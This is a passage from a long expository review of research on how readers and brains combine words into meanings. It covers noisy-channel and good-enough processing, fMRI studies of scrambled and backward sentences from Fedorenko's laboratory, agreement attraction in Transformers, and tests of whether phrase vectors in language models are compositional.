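Tabor and colleagues favour a self-organising explanation, in which each word comes with a fragment of sentence structure that has open slots. Fragments link up wherever they fit, so a good local link can compete with the correct analysis of the whole sentence. They consider two alternatives. Readers might first analyse a window of a few words, then pass the result to a mechanism that handles the full sentence. Or they might fail to analyse the sentence and try to salvage a part of it, which takes extra time when a part such as "the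 player tossed a frisbee" is available.

These effects became a standard problem for theories of sentence processing, and *Correcting the Incorrect* lists follow-up studies by Lars Konieczny and a co-author that supported them. But the original English result now looks much less secure. *Do local coherence effects exist in English reduced relative clauses?* repeated both designs with a large sample and found evidence against a large, immediate slowing of the "tossed" kind. It found only very weak evidence for the "prisoner" effect, and only when participants could go back to earlier words. The misleading phrases did cause a good deal of rereading, though not in every participant. The replication suggests that readers may have been recovering from an error, which fits the salvage account better than the idea that a local phrase competes from the moment it appears.

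Even at full strength, the effect would not show that people combine words without syntax. "The player tossed a frisbee" misleads readers because it is grammatical on its own. The comparison of "prisoner" and "gold" shows that meaning also affects which local combinations distract readers, but both nouns come before the verb in a grammatical order. These experiments therefore concern how much of a sentence's grammar readers apply at once, whereas overlooked swaps concern whether readers need the correct word order at all.

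### A rough meaning or a repaired sentence

One of psychologists' two general explanations for such mistakes is good-enough processing, which Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues proposed in 2002. It holds that readers often settle for a rough meaning and leave some of the grammar unresolved. For example, a reader takes "The white was cat big" to be about a big white cat and keeps reading. This is close to syntax-independent composition, although readers may still use grammar when it is easy or the task requires it.

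According to noisy-channel inference, readers allow for errors in what they see or hear and work out what the writer probably meant. Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi applied this idea in 2013 to sentences in which a gift and its recipient seem to have changed places, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Taken literally, the mother gave the daughter to the candle. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible intended sentence is

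P(intended | perceived) = P(intended) × P(perceived | intended) / P(perceived)

P(intended), the prior, is how likely someone was to say that sentence. P(perceived | intended) is the chance that that sentence would turn into the words on the page through a slip by the writer or the reader. P(perceived) is the same for every candidate and only makes the results add up to 1. The table shows the calculation for three candidates, using invented numbers.

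| Intended sentence | Prior | Chance of becoming the perceived words | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.00098 | 16% |
| The mother gave the candle to the daughter | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 83% |
| The mother gave the daughter the candle | 0.499 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 1% |

The reader concludes that a "to" is missing before "the daughter". The literal reading doesn't require assuming an error, but people so rarely mean such a thing that one small slip is the better explanation. Swapping "the candle" and "the daughter" would give the same sensible meaning, but it is a much less likely slip in this example.

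A reader who settled for a rough meaning would also conclude that the daughter got the candle, so this sentence can't distinguish between the accounts. "The ball kicked the girl" is more useful because its sensible reading is just as obvious, but the sensible version, "The ball was kicked by the girl", has two more words. If the probability of losing each word is 0.01, the probability of losing both is 0.0001, and with the priors from the table, the literal reading has a probability of about 95%. A noisy-channel reader should therefore take the ball sentence literally more often than the candle sentence, while a reader who goes only by plausibility should treat them alike.

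The noisy-channel account also predicts that the surrounding text affects how a sentence is read. Someone who has just read several deliberately absurd sentences should expect more of them. If the prior for the literal candle sentence rises from 0.001 to 0.02, and the two sensible sentences share the rest equally, the probability of the literal reading rises from 16% to about 80%. Readers should also correct more in a text full of typing errors. Plausibility alone would not predict either change.

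The accounts also differ over what the reader ends up with. Noisy-channel inference produces a complete sentence, though not always the right one, whereas good-enough processing can leave pieces that contradict each other. The "prisoner" questions may be only weak evidence for such contradictions. The rates of yes answers to the two questions add up to 117%, but they add up to 114% even when the sentence includes "who was", so much of the excess over 100% may just be a tendency to say yes.

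The accounts are less distinct in practice. Mirault and colleagues count evidence for noisy input as support for good-enough processing. Huang and Staub adopt the noisy-channel explanation for overlooked swaps, but they also found that how often people overlook a swap depends on the frequency of the three-word sequence formed by the two words and the word before them. Readers might therefore repair word order using local word statistics, without analysing the whole sentence. Kauf and colleagues used backward sentences to separate repairing word order from combining words by meaning, both in brain imaging and in a task where people reorder words as they appear.

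### Whether the same words mislead language models

Psychologists have also studied agreement attraction, which is easy to test on language models. People read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both sentences are ungrammatical. The plural noun "cabinets" seems to satisfy the plural verb even though it isn't the subject. Matthew Wagers, Ellen Lau and Colin Phillips showed in 2009 that this effect appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrongly plural.

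In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (March 2026), von der Malsburg and Padó tested whether Transformers reproduce this whole pattern. They ran the 2009 sentences through eleven left-to-right models with between about 120 million and 4 billion parameters, and used surprisal at the verb to predict reading time.

The models closely resembled people on sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". Changing "poster" to "posters" reduced surprisal at "were" by about 2.4 bits on average, making the wrong verb roughly five times as probable. All eleven models showed this effect. Nine also showed a much smaller attraction effect when the subject was plural and the verb wrongly singular, which the human experiments had not found.

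The resemblance did not extend to sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote", where no model reproduced the human pattern. People again showed attraction only with a singular subject and a wrong verb. Eight of the models showed that effect too, but they also showed effects that people don't, and they differed from one another. For ten of the eleven, the correct verb was easier in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than in the version with "marines", although theory predicts that the singular noun should, if anything, make the verb harder.

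One possible reason is the position of the nouns. The misleading noun is closer to the verb than the subject is in the slogan sentence, but further away in the marine sentence, where the subject is right next to the verb. People are misled by both, so nearness can't fully explain their errors. The usual account is that when readers reach a plural verb, they search their memory for a plural noun and sometimes retrieve the wrong one. In the models, attraction was much stronger when the misleading noun was closer, as we would expect if they give more weight to recent words. But the verbs also differed. "Was" and "were" are easier to predict than verbs like "want", and von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that the models' estimates for the harder verbs may be unreliable.

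The Gemma-3 models, which include the largest tested, differed most from people here, and the GPT models came closer, so larger models were not more human-like. In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2026) tested comprehension instead of surprisal and found the opposite trend. Across seven difficult structures, the models' ranking from easiest to hardest became more similar to the human ranking as models grew. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored only 46.8% on garden-path sentences, compared with 93.7% on the other structures, so large models can also be misled by the start of a sentence.

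Language models and people may make similar mistakes for different reasons. A Transformer can attend to every earlier word and doesn't have the memory limits that psychologists use to explain attraction in people. Von der Malsburg and Padó also suggest that models may have learned the errors from their training text, since people write sentences like "The key to the cabinets were rusty" as well as misreading them. A model could then match human reading times on a familiar construction by copying what people write, without combining the words as people do.

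## Scrambled and backward sentences in the brain's language network

Reading experiments haven't settled whether people restore the order of swapped words before combining them. Brain imaging can also test this, because the language network responds strongly to sentences and much less to lists of unconnected words. If a scrambled sentence draws as strong a response as an intact one, the network is probably still combining the words. Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT used this reasoning in 2020 to conclude that composition doesn't depend on word order, but in 2024 it concluded that the network responds fully only when readers can work out a grammatical structure.

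### One sentence in several orders

For the 2020 study, Mollica and colleagues took 150 12-word sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. A program swapped a randomly chosen word with one of its neighbours, and repeated this until it had made one, three, five or seven swaps. In a second experiment, they also scrambled sentences to move related words apart, by placing neighbouring content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) at opposite ends of the sentence and the grammatical words in the middle.

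The table shows one sentence in each of these orders and in the backward order that Kauf and colleagues added in 2024. The intact and seven-swap versions come from the 2020 study, and the others are the same sentence reordered by the researchers' rules.

| Version | Word order |
|---|---|
| Intact | on their last day they were overwhelmed by farewell messages and gifts |
| One swap | on their last day they were overwhelmed by farewell and messages gifts |
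| Three swaps | on last their day they were overwhelmed farewell by and messages gifts |
| Seven swaps | their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts |
| Related words separated | last overwhelmed messages on they by their were and day farewell gifts |
| Backward | gifts and messages farewell by overwhelmed were they day last their on |

Most of the swaps disrupted the grammar. Even in the one-swap condition, 71% crossed a constituent boundary, and in the seven-swap condition 87% did. The longest stretch that was still grammatical and meaningful shrank from 12 words to an average of 8.5 after one swap and 4.5 after seven.

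The study had 47 participants, 16 in the first experiment and 32 in the second, with one person taking part in both. They read sentences in an fMRI scanner, one word at a time, at half a second per word. After each sentence they saw a single word and judged whether the sentence had contained it. As in the experiments by Shain and colleagues, the researchers located each person's language areas separately.

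### A number for local combinability

To predict which versions would still allow composition, Mollica and colleagues needed to measure how well nearby words go together. They used PMI with a sliding window of four words, so each word forms a pair with each of the three words after it. A 12-word sentence has 30 such pairs: 11 of adjacent words, 10 with one word in between and 9 with two. The researchers estimated the probabilities from Google's collection of word sequences and ignored negative values, which suggest that two words have no link worth making. Kauf and colleagues write the measure for a sentence of n words as

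local PMI = 1 / (3(n − 2)) × Σ max(0, PMI(wᵢ, wⱼ))

where the sum covers every pair of words no more than three positions apart. For 12 words, 3(n − 2) is 30, the number of pairs.

A single swap hardly changes local PMI. Each of the two words loses at most one partner at one edge of its window and gains one at the other, so at least 28 of the 30 pairs stay the same. This explains why local PMI was about as high after seven swaps as in the intact sentences. Separating the related words reduced it to about the level of a list of unconnected words. Reversing a sentence doesn't change it, because every pair stays the same distance apart and local PMI doesn't depend on which word comes first.

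The measure also ignores grammar. It gives little weight to words like "the" and "by", which occur next to almost everything, although they indicate much of a sentence's structure. Mollica and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is coarse but argue that it can still be useful if it accounts for the brain's responses.

### A response that did not fall

In the first experiment, intact sentences raised the fMRI signal in the language areas by 1.06% compared with looking at a fixation mark. Sentences with seven swaps raised it by 0.06 percentage points more (95% interval −0.15 to 0.27). The results are therefore consistent with a small drop, but not with one as large as the 0.73-point difference between intact sentences and word lists.

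The second experiment gave the same result for one, three and five swaps. But when the scrambling moved related words apart, the response was 0.35 points lower than the 0.90 for intact sentences. The response to word lists was 0.46 points lower. Mollica and colleagues concluded that the language network's main work is composition, which can happen in an ungrammatical word order as long as combinable words are near each other. In the separated sentences, words that had been neighbours were about eight words apart on average. The researchers took this as a sign that the language areas work with stretches of about five to seven words at a time.

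The pattern was less uniform in individual regions. In the first experiment, five swaps slightly reduced the response in the anterior temporal area, which the two-word experiments linked to combining concepts, and slightly raised it in one frontal area. Neither change recurred reliably in the second experiment, so they may be noise.

Participants' brains may have responded equally to the scrambled sentences, but 76 other people rated the sentences as less natural the more swaps they contained. Mollica and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, and the estimates imply an average of about 6.3 for intact sentences, 4.3 after one swap, 2.8 after three, 2.3 after five and 2.0 after seven.

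The researchers considered two other explanations for the steady response. The first is that the scrambled sentences still contained intact stretches long enough to drive the network. This seems unlikely, because earlier experiments had shown that the response grows with the length of a coherent stretch, so it should have fallen as the longest stretch shrank from 12 words to 4.5.

The other possibility is that participants unscrambled the sentences in their heads. To test this, the researchers asked 180 people online to restore scrambled sentences to their proper order. Success fell with each increase in the number of swaps, while the brain response had stayed level. The online participants also had all the words in front of them and as much time as they liked, unlike participants in the scanner. Unscrambling also takes effort, but the language areas had shown no increase in activity.

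The restoration results weaken the unscrambling explanation less than they first appear to. Converted to probabilities, the estimates suggest that a typical person restored about 85% of sentences after one swap, 74% after three, 61% after five and 53% after seven, excluding answers with the wrong number of words. For sentences with separated words, the figure was about 21%. So people could often restore sentences even after seven swaps, and their success fell most sharply in the same condition where brain activity dropped.

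Readers also don't need to recover the exact original sentence. "They were overwhelmed by farewell gifts and messages on their last day" would count as a failure in this task, although it is a good sentence with the same meaning. A better test would measure whether people can find some grammatical order.

### Rearranging sentences word by word

Kauf and colleagues designed such a test. Participants saw the first word of a sentence in a box on a screen, then revealed the others one at a time. After each new word, they could drag the boxes into whatever order seemed most likely. The next word then appeared at the end of that order. The researchers used 35 of the 2020 sentences in seven versions: intact, with one, three, five or seven swaps, with related words separated, and backward.

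They scored the final orders by their average surprisal under a probabilistic grammar, a program that estimates how likely each word is given the grammatical structures that could be in progress. A low score means that the words fit together grammatically, even if their order differs from the original sentence.

By this measure, people could repair the swapped sentences. Their final orders were about as grammatical as the intact sentences, and the number of swaps mostly made no difference, although people again recovered the exact original order less often with each increase in swaps. The final orders were significantly less grammatical for sentences in which related words had been separated, and backward sentences had similar scores. The scores therefore match the brain responses that Mollica and colleagues had found, which changed little for local swaps but clearly for separated words.

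However, the task was much slower than reading. Participants took about 50 minutes to complete 35 sentences, some practice and 19 extra items, whereas those in the 2020 scanner experiments had half a second per word. The slow pace strengthens the conclusion about backward sentences, since people who can't repair them with unlimited time are unlikely to do so while reading. But the conclusion about swapped sentences is weaker, because repairing them by hand doesn't show that readers do so at half a second per word. Participants were also told to make the words grammatical, which readers may not try to do on their own.

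The choice of participants may also matter. Kauf and colleagues recruited 140 people but analysed only 72, excluding those who did badly on attention checks or on other reordering items. These exclusions are sensible for a demanding online task, but they favour people who are good at repairing sentences.

### Backward sentences and grammatical nonsense

The 2024 brain-imaging experiment used backward sentences and grammatical nonsense, for which the two accounts' predictions differ most clearly. If the network combines nearby words by meaning, it should respond normally to backward sentences and weakly to nonsense. If it needs grammatical structure, it should do the opposite.

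To make the nonsense sentences, the researchers replaced each content word with another of the same grammatical type, taken from elsewhere in their sentences. In an invented example, the farewell sentence might become "on their wooden bank they were borrowed by yearly windows and rivers".

Kauf and colleagues scanned 22 people and analysed the data from 21. Backward sentences drew about 67% of the response to normal sentences. Nonsense drew about 97%, which was not statistically different from the normal response. The next table shows each response in the two studies as a percentage of the response to intact sentences in the same experiment. These percentages are based on estimates from the researchers' statistical models, and for the 2024 study they are slightly lower than the ones the researchers report.

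| Material | 2020, first experiment | 2020, second experiment | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | 107% | 103% | |
| Three swaps | 110% | 89% | |
| Five swaps | 103% | 98% | |
| Seven swaps | 106% | | |
| Related words separated | | 61% | |
| Backward | | | 62% |
| Grammatical nonsense | | | 94% |
| Jabberwocky | | | 48% |
| Word lists | 31% | 49% | 47% |
| Nonword lists | 6% | | 25% |

Mollica and colleagues had argued that being able to combine nearby words is both sufficient and necessary for a full response. The backward sentences count against sufficiency, because their nearby words are as closely associated as those of normal sentences, yet the response fell by about a third, roughly as far as it had in 2020 for sentences with related words moved apart. The nonsense sentences count against necessity, because the response stayed high although their nearby words rarely belong together.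 Kauf and colleagues concluded that the network builds meaning according to syntax, and that readers first correct the order of swapped sentences, as in noisy-channel inference.

The backward result is harder to reconcile with the 2020 account than the nonsense result. That account allowed word classes to guide composition, and in the nonsense sentence "wooden" is still an adjective next to a noun. A reader could combine "wooden" and "bank" because properties apply to objects, without having seen the two words together. Kauf and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that the syntactic side of combinability may be what matters. The nonsense result therefore rules out a reader who depends on familiar associations, but not one who combines nearby words by class. That second reader should have done well on backward sentences, though, because reversing a sentence keeps the same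 words next to each other.

The 97% figure for the nonsense result is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference from the normal response of 1.45 points runs from −0.38 to 0.22, so the true response could be as much as a quarter lower than normal. Backward sentences still drew more activity than word lists, by about 0.22 points. If that difference is reliable, local associations may contribute to the response even when the order is wrong.

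Jabberwocky sentences drew only 48% of the normal response, about the same as word lists, even though readers can work out much of the sentences' structure. This is evidence against the strongest version of the 2024 conclusion, that being able to build a syntactic structure is enough to engage the network fully. Real words must therefore matter too, either because the network combines their meanings or, as Kauf and colleagues suggest, because they carry information about how they fit into a sentence.

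The 2024 scanner experiment included no sentences with local swaps, so swapped and backward sentences can be compared only across experiments with different participants. The procedures also differed. In 2024 each word appeared for only 350 milliseconds, and participants had to remember only the last word, so they could do the task without trying to understand the sentences. They also saw three items of the same kind in a row and could have stopped trying once they recognised a series of backward sentences. These differences might explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it, since participants had no more reason to try to understand grammatical nonsense than backward sentences.

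### How much order the swaps left intact

The results may conflict less than the conclusions do. A twelve-word sentence contains 66 pairs of words, and each swap of neighbouring words reverses the order of one pair. After seven swaps, at least 59 of the 66 pairs (89%) are still in their original order, whereas reversing the sentence reverses all 66. The first study therefore showed that composition tolerates small changes to word order, but it couldn't show that it works without word order.

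Moving related words apart also disturbs word order more than swapping neighbours does. In the example in the first table, it reverses 22 pairs of words, about three times as many as the seven-swap version. Mollica and colleagues attributed the low response to distance, but the loss of order could have caused some or all of it. Backward sentences keep the distances between words but reverse their order, and the results for them suggest that order matters a great deal.

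This leaves room for an explanation between the two the laboratory has defended. Readers might use word order as one source of evidence among several and build a structure from a slightly disordered sentence without first repairing it. Swapped sentences would then produce a normal response because most of the evidence still supports the correct structure. In a backward sentence, word order would consistently mislead readers. For instance, English readers expect "the" to begin a phrase, but here it ends one.

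Under this explanation, backward sentences would be hard because they go against what English readers have learned, and someone who grew up with them would presumably read them easily. Researchers have tried something similar with language models by training them on reversed text. Neither imaging study can distinguish this kind of flexible analysis from a quick repair in people, because both should leave the language areas as active as usual.

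### Does the multiple demand network do the repairs?

If readers repair scrambled sentences, some part of the brain should work harder when there is more to repair. Mollica and colleagues searched the whole brain and found four areas that responded more to sentences with five swaps than to intact ones. These areas were in the middle of the frontal lobes on both sides and in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. They also responded more to a hard test of spatial memory than to an easy one, and did not respond more to sentences than to nonwords. This pattern is typical of the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of mental effort.

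Activity in the multiple demand network rose with the number of swaps, then fell when the scrambling separated related words. Mollica and colleagues suggested that people work harder to understand a sentence as it becomes more disordered, until they give up. Kauf and colleagues found that this network also responded more to backward sentences than to normal ones. They concluded that the network does the extra work of restoring the order, which would explain why the language areas show no extra activity for swapped sentences.

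The evidence that the multiple demand network repairs scrambled sentences is weak. Kauf and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that the network responds more to word lists and nonword lists than to sentences, although a list has no original order to restore. People also failed to repair backward sentences in the reordering task, so high activity can't be a sign of successful repair. Effort would explain all these results more simply. Mollica and colleagues suggested more cautiously that the network might provide attention or working memory rather than carry out repairs.

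The network seems to contribute little to ordinary grammatical analysis. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*, it shows little or no sensitivity to syntactic complexity. Its response to scrambled sentences therefore seems to reflect something beyond normal reading, either the work of repairing the sentence or just its difficulty.

If the multiple demand network restores the order before the language network combines the words, it should become active no later than the language network. fMRI is too slow to test this, so Kauf and colleagues propose recording from electrodes inside the skull. They also predict that scrambling should affect the language areas more in children and older adults, because the multiple demand network develops slowly and declines with age.

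### What a strong response can show

Both studies treat the size of the response as a sign of how much composition occurs, but size also depends on difficulty. MIT News describes a study, also from Fedorenko's laboratory, in which the language network responded most to odd sentences such as "Buy sell signals remains a particular" and barely to "We were sitting on the couch," though people surely understood the sentence about the couch at least as well.

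A swapped sentence could therefore increase activity because it is odd and reduce it because its words are harder to combine, leaving the total unchanged. The two effects would have to cancel out at almost every level of scrambling in two experiments, which seems unlikely but not impossible. Memory results are some independent evidence that people understood the swapped sentences. Participants in the 2020 study remembered which words had appeared about as well after swaps as in intact sentences, and less well when related words were far apart. People generally remember sentences better than lists, so this suggests that the participants had formed larger units of meaning. But neither study asked participants what the sentences meant.

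Nonsense sentences show more clearly that a response in the language network is different from understanding. A separate group of people rated them as less meaningful than normal sentences and somewhat less grammatical. In another task, participants chose each next word of a sentence from two options. They were slower and less accurate with nonsense sentences, and the delay appeared at the first choice. Plausibility therefore affects reading immediately, even though it hardly changes the language network's overall response.

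Kauf and colleagues found that areas responding more to plausible sentences than to nonsense lie outside the language network. These areas behaved similarly to the default mode network, a set of areas that become less active during demanding tasks. Building on this result, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the language network produces only a shallow meaning, based on how people use words, and that other areas relate it to knowledge of the world. If they are right, we learn more from the experiments about what the language network needs to produce this shallow meaning than about how a reader arrives at a sensible interpretation. A reader could still use plausibility to understand a swapped sentence, but would do so partly outside the language network.

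Prediction could also explain the 2024 results. Kauf and colleagues rule out the idea that the network responds to whatever is predictable overall, because nonsense is hard to predict and still drew a strong response. However, readers of nonsense can still predict the class of the next word, such as a noun after "their wooden", and they have far fewer cues for this in backward sentences. The researchers accept that this kind of syntactic prediction fits their data. They doubt that it can be fully separated from building a structure, since words that fit into a structure are always predictable to some degree. On either explanation, the network would be using syntax, but the results don't show that it works out a complete grammatical analysis.

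### Evidence from languages with freer word order

The 2024 study still appears to be a preprint. Casto and colleagues, who include its senior author, cite it as one in the November 2026 version of their paper. No one seems to have directly replicated the study or published a reply to it yet.

English is also especially likely to show an effect of word order, because it has few endings to mark which word is the subject and which is the object. Kauf and colleagues call for tests in languages with more flexible order, where readers might understand reversed sentences much better. In 2022, MIT News reported that the laboratory was already comparing how many words the language system handles at once in speakers of six languages, including Turkish, Mandarin and Finnish.

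Japanese speakers can move phrases around because particles mark their roles. *Unified Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Processing of Word Order Permutations of Arguments* (Asami, Naoe and colleagues, 2026) reports an fMRI experiment that used this freedom and analysed data from 30 people. Each sentence had a subject, an object, a verb and an adverb, and the researchers swapped the positions of the subject and the adverb. In Japanese, adverbs like "quickly" normally follow the subject, those like "by the way" normally come before it, and those like "two days ago" can do either. Putting the adverb first is therefore unusual for "quickly", putting the subject first is unusual for "by the way", and neither order is unusual for "two days ago".

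Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus and the posterior superior temporal sulcus followed this pattern. It was higher for the unusual order with "quickly" and "by the way", and did not differ reliably with "two days ago". The effects were small, and a whole-brain search did not detect them. Still, word predictability does not easily explain them. By GPT-2's estimates, the "quickly" sentences were slightly less predictable in their normal order, which should have produced the opposite result. The analysis also controlled for GPT-2's surprisal.

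The Japanese result shows that the brain can register a change in the order of neighbouring phrases even when the language permits it and the meaning stays the same. In that respect it supports a role for syntax. But all the sentences were grammatical and needed no repair, and the response went up rather than down, so we can't infer from this experiment how Japanese readers would respond to random swaps or backward sentences.

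*Tracking neural trajectories of word combinations in a flexible word-order language* (Lee and Pylkkänen, 2026) comes closer to testing an ungrammatical swap. It used three-word Korean sentences whose normal order corresponds to "babies all cute". Korean also allows "all cute babies" and "cute all babies", but not "all babies cute". Participants saw all three words together for 300 milliseconds and then did a matching task. People usually do better on such tasks with a sentence than with a list of words.

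In an online experiment with 33 people, this advantage was strongest for the normal order and for "all cute babies", weaker for "cute all babies", and absent for the ungrammatical order. Yet the ungrammatical order is only one swap away from the normal one. With just three words, every word is close to the others, so Mollica and colleagues' measure of local PMI would be the same for all four orders. A reader who combined nearby words by meaning alone should have had the same advantage for all of them.

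This preliminary result comes from a conference poster. Lee and Pylkkänen were still collecting MEG data when they submitted the abstract, so there is no evidence yet about how the brain responds to the four orders. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that readers easily repair a single swap, although 300 milliseconds may be too short for a repair, or the matching task may give people no reason to attempt one.

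## Predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts

Researchers can test composition more directly in language models than with brain imaging, because they can read a model's vector for "tasty apple" and compare it with its vectors for "tasty" and "apple". If a simple function of the two word vectors estimates the phrase vector well, including for new phrases, the phrases have local composition in Liu and Neubig's sense. Researchers have found good fits in many models, though some of this success comes from how they measure fit.

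### Fitting a function and measuring the error

The usual measure is tree reconstruction error, which Andreas introduced in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019). The "tree" is the diagram of how a phrase divides into parts. Suppose a phrase x has two parts, a and b, and write r(x) for the model's vector for x. In Liu and Neubig's version, researchers choose a family of functions F and find the member that makes the average error over N phrases as small as possible:

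f̂ = the f in F that minimises (1/N) × Σ d( r(x), f(r(a), r(b)) )

The error for a single phrase is then d( r(x), f̂(r(a), r(b)) ). The distance d is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

The choice of F is important. Andreas proved that if researchers allow any function at all, some function will always have zero error, because it can simply list the right answer for every pair of parts. The philosophers' principle of compositionality has the same weakness. Researchers therefore keep to simple functions and test them on phrases that they left out of the fitting. Liu and Neubig compared these:

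| Function | Predicted phrase vector | What the researchers fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | r(a) + r(b) | Nothing |
| One part alone | r(a) or r(b) | Nothing |
| Weighted sum | α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) | Two weights |
| Affine function | α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) + β | Two weights and a constant term |
| Small neural network | Three layers, with a nonlinear step between them | Three matrices |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "tasty" is (1, 2), "apple" is (3, 0) and "tasty apple" is (3, 1). The sum of the parts is (4, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the phrase vector, so the error is 0.01. The sum would be the same for "apple tasty". A weighted sum can give the two orders different vectors if it weights the first and second words differently.

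### The treebank phrases

Liu and Neubig took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts in which linguists have marked the constituents. They used a program to divide each phrase in two based on these marks. They ran the phrases and their parts through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are all small models by today's standards. They represented a whole phrase either by the average of the last layer's vectors over all positions or by the vector at a single position, which was the last token for GPT-2 and a special token at the start for the others.

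The affine function gave the highest average similarity in all seven combinations of model and vector type for which they list these scores. With BERT's averaged vectors, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.890 for the small network and 0.821 for the sum. For BERT's single-position vectors, the fitted function was

r("green eggs and ham") ≈ 12 r("green eggs") + 20 r("and ham") + β

Because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, only the ratios between 12, 20 and β matter. The other models also tended to give more weight to the right-hand part.

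The right-hand part alone was a good predictor, with a similarity of 0.889 for BERT's averaged vectors. One likely reason is that the average over the whole phrase and the average over its right-hand part come from mostly the same words. The most common type of phrase in the collection is a preposition followed by a noun phrase, such as "in the marketplace", where the right-hand part contains nearly all the words. This overlap would also explain why longer phrases were much more predictable with averaged vectors (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79) but not with single-position vectors (−0.07 to 0.17). Some of the fit therefore probably has little to do with composition.

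### Vectors in a narrow cone

The scores are also high because a language model's vectors tend to point in similar directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they are opposites once we subtract the shared 10. If every vector in a model contains such a shared component, almost any prediction will look accurate. With RoBERTa's single-position vectors, the vector of the left-hand part alone had a similarity of 0.9985 to the vector of the whole phrase.

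An untrained network can score well on this kind of prediction. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, predicted sentence vectors by adding up vectors for the things a sentence mentions, such as a location or a film genre. For an untrained BERT, the average similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.9884, and it was 0.9882 when they shuffled which sentences went with which labels. After 20,000 training steps, the score had fallen to 0.879, but the shuffled score had fallen further, to 0.772. So the trained vectors carried information about what the sentences mentioned, even though the raw score was lower.

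To correct for the cone, Liu and Neubig measured how far each prediction was from the vector of a random phrase, then divided the average error by this average distance. A ratio of 1 means predictions are, on average, no closer to the right phrase than to a random one. For the affine function and BERT's averaged vectors, the ratio was 0.21, so the fit is much better than chance.

With DeBERTa's single-position vectors, the affine function had a raw similarity of 0.9997, but its corrected ratio was 0.94, which is close to chance. Liu and Neubig write that the affine function still performs best in most cases after the correction, but in their figures it has the lowest (best) ratio in only three of eight combinations, all with averaged vectors. For RoBERTa's single-position vectors, the right-hand part alone did slightly better than the affine function. (The figures for GPT-2's single-position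 vectors are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.) The results are good evidence that simple functions can predict many phrase vectors, but weaker evidence that the affine function is the right one.

### Do people agree about which phrases are compositional?

If the error measures composition of meaning, it should be larger for idioms. A "gravy train", for example, is a way of making easy money and has nothing to do with gravy or trains. Andreas found some support for this using simple word vectors, trained so that each two-word phrase also got its own vector. The correlation between the error and people's ratings of how compositional a phrase is was −0.34. Errors were among the smallest for "application form" and "research project" and among the largest for "lip service" and "nest egg".

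Model scores matched human ratings less closely in the Transformers that Liu and Neubig tested. They worried that people in earlier datasets had rated common phrases as more compositional, so a model could match the ratings by tracking frequency. They therefore paired idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, such as "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated about 1,000 phrases for compositionality on a three-point scale. Correlations between these ratings and the models' scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, with RoBERTa highest.

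The models were also bad at identifying the idiom in a pair of phrases. RoBERTa's single-position vectors did best, with 60% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Its averaged vectors placed "advertisement revenue" among the least compositional phrases, although the phrase's meaning is plain from its parts. Most of the models also gave longer phrases higher scores, while the human ratings had no clear relation to length.

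In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) compared phrases with substitutes instead of fitting a function. A model that represents "eager beaver" correctly should give it a vector closer to that of "hardworking person" than to that of "impatient rodent". They tested 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds on models ranging from simple word vectors to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. To correct for the narrow cone, they rescaled each model's similarities, using the similarity between a compound and a random replacement as the lower limit. They concluded that the models represented idioms poorly despite the high raw similarities, and relied on superficial clues from the individual words. These results, obtained with an independent method, support Liu and Neubig's finding that a model's vectors don't reliably separate idioms from ordinary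 phrases.

### Compound words in newer models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested newer models on 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". They compared BERT with commercial embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a text into a single vector. They tried six functions: the sum, a weighted sum, multiplication, a small neural network, ridge regression and dilation, which stretches one vector in the direction of the other. Ridge regression is more flexible than Liu and Neubig's affine function because each number in the predicted vector can depend on every number in both parts' vectors.

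To correct for the cone, they compared the similarities between predicted and actual vectors with the similarities between randomly paired compounds. They measured how far apart the two distributions were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Sum: similarity | Sum: separation from random pairs | Regression: similarity | Regression: separation from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
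| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

BERT has the highest similarities but by far the lowest separation, so its high similarities are mostly an effect of the cone. For the three newer models, the plain sum separates real compounds from random pairs almost as well as regression does. Regression gives higher similarities, but Nagar and colleagues mention a held-out test set only for the small network. If they tested the regression on the compounds they fitted it to, its advantage may be partly due to overfitting. The sum can't overfit because it has no fitted parameters. Multiplication failed for every model, although it best fitted activity in part of Broca's area in the fMRI study of two-word phrases.

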